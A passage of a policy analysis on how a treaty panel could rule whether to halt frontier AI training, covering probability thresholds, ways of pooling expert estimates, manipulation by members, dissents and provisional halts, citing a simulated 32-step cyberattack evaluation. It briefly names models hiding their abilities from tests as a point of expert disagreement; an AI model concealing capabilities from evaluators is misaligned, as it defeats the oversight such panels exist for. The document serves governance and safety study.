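The capability needs an observable test because vague descriptions allow similar models to be treated differently. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High under its policy and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result triggered no requirements. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum under which a single completed attack, within a fixed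 budget, would require safeguards from any company.

A pass settles the ruling. After a failure, the members still have to estimate the probability that the model would pass if testers drew out its full capability.

### Where the 10% comes from

The expected-loss formula gives a threshold of 10% if a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false halt. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests starting instead from a risk threshold, which limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself, but they are harder to apply because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. The paper therefore recommends using a risk threshold to help choose the capability threshold, then relying mainly on the capability threshold for decisions.

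The same approach can help to set the probability. Suppose the parties will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance that a training run leads to a catastrophe, and they believe that a model with the ability would cause one with probability 1 in 1,000. The highest probability of the ability they can accept is then

(1/10,000) / (1/1,000) = 10%

If they think a model with the ability would cause a catastrophe with probability 1 in 100, the threshold falls to 1%. This calculation leaves out the loss from a false halt, except to the extent that the parties considered it when they chose 1 in 10,000, so it can give a different answer from the expected-loss formula. Negotiators who try both will at least learn which of their assumptions conflict.

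Other industries accept only much smaller risks. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the regulator sets that limit, not the airlines or manufacturers. The 10% in the halt rule is not directly comparable with that limit, because it is the probability that an ability exists, and a catastrophe would require several more things to go wrong.

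Koessler and colleagues would probably object to basing the decision on any such figure alone, because they think risk thresholds should "inform" decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. Applying a halt rule means answering an easier question, whether a model has an ability, but the answer still depends on expert judgment when the tests are inconclusive.

### Twelve estimates and six ways to pool them

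Suppose a model fails the test. Seven panel members put the probability that it has the ability at 5%, three at 20% and two at 60%.

| Method | Result | Ruling at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 17.9% | Yes |
| Average without the highest and lowest estimates | 15.0% | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | 12.0% | Yes |
| Median | 5% | No |
| Majority vote | 5 of 12 are above 10% | No |
| One-third vote | 5 of 12 are above 10% | Yes |

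To calculate the geometric mean of odds, convert each probability to odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, 20% is 1 to 4, and 60% is 3 to 2. Then multiply the twelve odds and take the twelfth root:

twelfth root of [(1/19)⁷ × (1/4)³ × (3/2)²] = 0.136

Odds of 0.136 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.136/1.136, or 12.0%.

The median and the majority vote don't depend on how far each member's probability is from the threshold. If the two most worried members moved from 60% to 99%, neither result would change, which is a serious fault in a rule meant to prevent unlikely but very harmful mistakes. If each member is equally likely to be the one with the right probability, the panel should use the average, which is 0.179 here. With a loss of 9 for a missed crossing and 1 for a false halt, the expected loss is 9 × 0.179, or 1.6, for a no and 1 × 0.821, or 0.8, for a yes.

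One panelist could more than double this panel's median, even though people usually defend the median as hard to manipulate because one extreme estimate barely moves it. The panel is split seven to five, so if one of the seven moved from 5% to 20%, the two middle estimates would be 5% and 20%, and the median would rise from 5% to 12.5%.

### What research on forecasting adds

Forecasters disagree about which average is best. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the simple average. In one example, a person hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and doesn't know which to trust. If one of them is right and each is equally likely to be, the probability is 5.5%, the simple average. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

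The geometric mean of odds has tended to do slightly better than the simple average on resolved forecasting questions. Giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records seems to matter more than the choice of formula, but a new panel would have no track records to use.

The best method also depends on whether the experts have the same evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of two experts who both start at one half and move to two thirds. If they saw the same evidence, the combined estimate should be two thirds. But suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and each expert has seen a different toss land heads. Each expert alone would put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, but together their evidence puts it at three quarters. Averaging their estimates can't give three quarters, because an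 average is never higher than the highest estimate.

Forecasters often correct for this by "extremizing", which moves the pooled figure further from 50%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows mathematically that, for a pooling method closely related to the geometric mean of odds, a small adjustment of this kind is more likely to help than to hurt.

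A small amount of extremizing, which raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, could change the halt panel's ruling. A power of 1.11 would lower the panel's pooled probability from 12.0% to 9.8%, and the ruling would become no.

But 50% may be the wrong point to push away from. Suppose every member would have said 5% before seeing any evidence. The seven who still say 5% have then learned nothing that changed their minds, while the other five have found reasons to worry. Three of them have multiplied their odds by 4.75 and two by 28.5. If all five have separate evidence, the panel should combine it by multiplying:

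1/19 × 4.75³ × 28.5² ≈ 4,600

Odds of 4,600 to 1 are close to certainty. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting points, assuming that all twelve members have separate evidence.

| Estimate everyone started from | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 20% | 0.02% |

No real panel would look like this, because its members would all read the same test reports. But even a little separate evidence could matter when the pooled figure is close to the threshold, so the panel should share its evidence before pooling estimates. Members could write down private estimates, exchange their reasons and evidence, and then estimate again. This is the basis of the Delphi method, which forecasters have used for decades. Once everyone has seen all the evidence, averaging is a sensible way to combine estimates that still differ.

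Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried a Delphi panel made up entirely of AI. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini different expert roles and asked them 100 forecasting questions whose answers the researchers knew but the model did not. On these questions, the copies' pooled estimates were better calibrated than those of Metaculus, a forecasting site. The copies also tended to disagree more on questions they got wrong, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. If human panels behave similarly, a pooled estimate of 12% deserves less trust when individual estimates range from 5% to 60% than when everyone agrees.

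A halt panel could use an AI panel to check its work, since an AI panel is cheap and easy to rerun. But copies of one model share its blind spots, so they can all give the same wrong answer. It would also be awkward to rely on one developer's AI when deciding whether to halt the training of another AI from that developer.

### Whether members are answering the same question

The two members at 60% may know something that the others don't. They may also have understood the capability differently, in which case more evidence won't bring them closer to the rest.

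Anterola and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's rules on biological and chemical weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold. Its higher threshold, taken literally, covered "many models already", which Anthropic said it had not intended. With wording like that, two careful panel members could agree on every test result and still give very different probabilities.

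The phrase "no human help" in the stipulated rule could cause the same trouble. Suppose the two members at 60% believe the model could do the job if engineers restarted crashed machines, and they don't count restarts as help, but the other members do. Once an official has decided whether restarts count as help, every member should estimate again.

| What the official decides | New estimates | Average | Ruling |
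|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts count as help | Seven at 5%, two at 10%, three at 20% | 9.6% | No |
| Restarts don't count as help | Seven at 15%, three at 20%, two at 60% | 23.8% | Yes |

The original average of 17.9% was not an estimate for either question. The panel can ask each member for an estimate under both readings to find out whether wording is the problem. If the members' estimates for each reading converge, they already agreed about the model. Every member should answer, which did not happen in the follow-ups to Anthropic's staff survey.

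A disagreement may also concern one step in the reasoning, such as how often models hide abilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams that link the probabilities of separate events and are updated as evidence arrives. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly breaks a path to harm into steps and estimates each one. If all twelve members filled in the same diagram, they could see which step they disagree on and whether a further test could settle it.

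### Members who know the threshold

Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Panel members can also lower their estimates once they know that 10% stops the training.

Some pooling methods are much easier to exploit than others. The next table covers two kinds of exaggeration. In the first, one of the seven members who put the probability at 5% writes 0.01% to prevent a halt. In the second, all twelve members believe the probability is 5%, so honest reports would not lead to a halt, but one member writes 99% to force one.

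| Method | One member writes 0.01% | One member writes 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 17.5%, yes | 12.8%, yes |
| Average without the highest and lowest | 15.0%, yes | 5.0%, no |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.5%, no | 9.0%, no |
| Median | 5%, no | 5%, no |

A single member can cause a false halt under the simple average, or prevent a halt under the geometric mean of odds, where one estimate of exactly zero makes the pooled estimate zero. Dropping the highest and lowest estimates before averaging prevents both problems, so it is probably the best choice for this rule. It doesn't protect against two members working together. If ten members write 5% and two write 99%, the result is 14.4%, so no government or company should be able to choose more than one member.

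This method also has a drawback, because the member with the highest estimate may be the only one who noticed the crucial evidence. Members can reduce this risk by sharing evidence before they give their final estimates.

Members can also prevent a halt by refusing to give a number. If the two members at 60% write only that they "cannot rule the ability out", the average of the other ten is 9.5% and the ruling is no, even though those two wanted a halt. But if every refusal counted as a high estimate, a member could force a halt without defending any figure. It would be better to appoint reserve members in advance and have one replace anyone who refuses. A member who can defend only a range could still take part if the treaty fixes which point in the range counts.

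To limit shading by companies, Koessler and colleagues suggest using more assessors from outside the company, or splitting a risk into steps and giving each to a different assessor. An assessor who sees only one step has less idea of what the total will be. Splitting the work makes deliberate coordination harder, but it doesn't help if every assessor errs in the same direction, because small errors multiply. If a path to harm has five steps and each assessor lowers the estimate by a fifth, the final figure is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of what it should be.

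### Written dissents

A treaty could require any member who disagrees with the ruling to publish their reasons. This would make hedging harder, because the member would have to explain why the evidence supports 8% and not 12%. Readers could also see whether members disagreed about the facts or the wording, as they could with WHO's committee on mpox.

Barrett and colleagues describe a useful format, the "sentencing statement", in which an evaluator declares that the evidence supports a claim and explains why. The evaluator also lists the doubts they explored and the evidence that would disprove the claim. If a member wrote that a successful 30-day training run would change their mind, the testers would know what to try next.

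The objection to named dissents is that they expose members to pressure. A member who works in the developer's country, or hopes to work for the developer later, may prefer to keep quiet and agree with the majority. The developer's lawyers would also use every dissent against the halt. Anonymous dissents avoid some of this pressure, but in a field with few experts, readers could often guess who wrote them. One compromise is to publish the reasons at once and the names after several years. A dissent still doesn't change the ruling, so it helps the next review more than the current one.

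### Numbers and false precision

Company policies rarely state the acceptable level of risk as a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 10% on this point because it described its risk levels only in words. Jackson and colleagues think thresholds should be quantitative "so that we know when we are approaching them", even when the estimates are uncertain.

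The main objection to using numbers is that they can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare very different risks. Ziosi and colleagues list this among the field's open problems and add that researchers have hardly explored how well expert estimates work for AI. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of putting numbers on confidence and only one had a positive opinion.

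Expressing confidence in words instead of numbers doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the panel can rule without a precise number as long as it can tell whether the probability is above or below the threshold.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that an advanced model with open public access would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. Many of their inputs are rough assumptions of their own. Their figure for existing harm could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but the added harm stays above their $1 billion reference point across that whole range. Their conclusion about restricted access for vetted users is much less secure because it depends on the figures they choose.

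False precision is therefore mostly a problem near the threshold, where the example panel is. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, and that companies often leave it out. A treaty could add one by halting at 7% instead of 10%. But the 10% threshold already reflects how bad each mistake would be, so a margin makes sense only if the panel's estimates are likely to be too low.

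The wording of the question matters too. Patients are more willing to accept a drug when told of a 90% chance of no side effects than when told of a 10% chance of some. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise stating the chance of the bad outcome. The panel should report a 15% chance that the model has the ability rather than an 85% chance that it doesn't.

### What a default of yes demands from developers

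Under the stipulated rule, the ruling defaults to yes only if the panel misses its deadline or the developer withholds access. A stricter treaty could default to yes whenever the developer fails to prove that the model lacks the ability.

The developer would probably respond with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Barrett and colleagues studied a type that argues that the system lacks a dangerous ability. They found that even a small argument needs extraordinary certainty in each part. If an argument has seven independent parts and fails when any one of them is false, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires confidence p in each part, where

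p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.3%

With a 10% threshold, the developer needs only 90% confidence in the conclusion, but that still requires 98.5% confidence in each part of a seven-part argument, or more than 99.6% if there are 30 parts. Barrett and colleagues gave the seven parts of their example more realistic illustrative values, between 60% and 90%, which resulted in only 17% confidence in the whole argument.

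That doesn't mean there is an 83% chance that the model is dangerous, because the conclusion of a failed argument may still be true for other reasons. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that each additional claim lowers the total, even if it makes the reasoning more careful. A treaty that compared this figure directly with its threshold would halt almost everything.

A developer could do better with two separate arguments, provided they would fail for unrelated reasons. If each has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 9%, which is low enough for a 10% threshold.

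The other objection to a default of yes is that it would cause repeated false halts. A low threshold makes some of these unavoidable. If the panel's figure is 15% and its estimates are accurate, 85% of the halts at that figure will prove unnecessary. A developer with four such models a year could expect about 3.4 false halts, and if each lasted 90 days, its training would be stopped for most of the year. The parties may still think that worthwhile, but they should expect it when they sign. If they don't, the first few false halts will probably lead them to raise the threshold or to pick panel members who write lower numbers.

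### A short halt followed by a fuller ruling

The treaty could reduce the cost by making the first halt provisional. If the pooled estimate is above 10%, training stops for 45 days while testers look harder for the ability. The panel then rules again. This partly answers Koessler and colleagues' objection to letting numbers determine decisions, because a rough estimate would lead only to a short halt and more testing.

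As in the earlier example of a 45-day halt, the benefit depends on the tests. How good they must be depends on the panel's estimate. Let p be that estimate and m the probability that a new test would miss the ability if the model had it. Suppose a model without the ability always fails. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

This is below 10% when m is less than (1 − p) / (9p). The table shows how often the test must detect the ability (1 − m) to meet that limit.

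| Estimate before the test | How often the test must catch the ability |
|---|---|
| 12.0% | 19% of the time |
| 15.0% | 37% |
| 17.9% | 49% |
| 60% | 93% |

When the starting probability is 15%, a fairly mediocre test is enough to end the halt. If the test would detect the ability 40% of the time and the model fails it, the probability falls to 9.6%. The two members who start at 60% would need a far better test to change their minds, and the panel should ask them in advance what test would be good enough.

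The main objection is that short halts can add up to a long one. Four 45-day provisional halts in a year would stop training for 180 days, and a panel that thinks of them as harmless will order them too easily. The treaty could copy the FRONTIER Act's rule against a second provisional order on the same activity without materially new facts. It should also pause the 45-day count while a developer delays access, since otherwise the developer could delay until the halt expires.

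The 45 days may also be too short to build a good test or run a laboratory trial. If the testers learn nothing new, the panel will end the provisional halt with the same 15% it had at the start.

That is still above the stipulated 10% threshold, so the final ruling is yes and training stays stopped until the 90-day review. If a treaty instead let the halt lapse, its default ruling would be no, regardless of any language about caution in its text.
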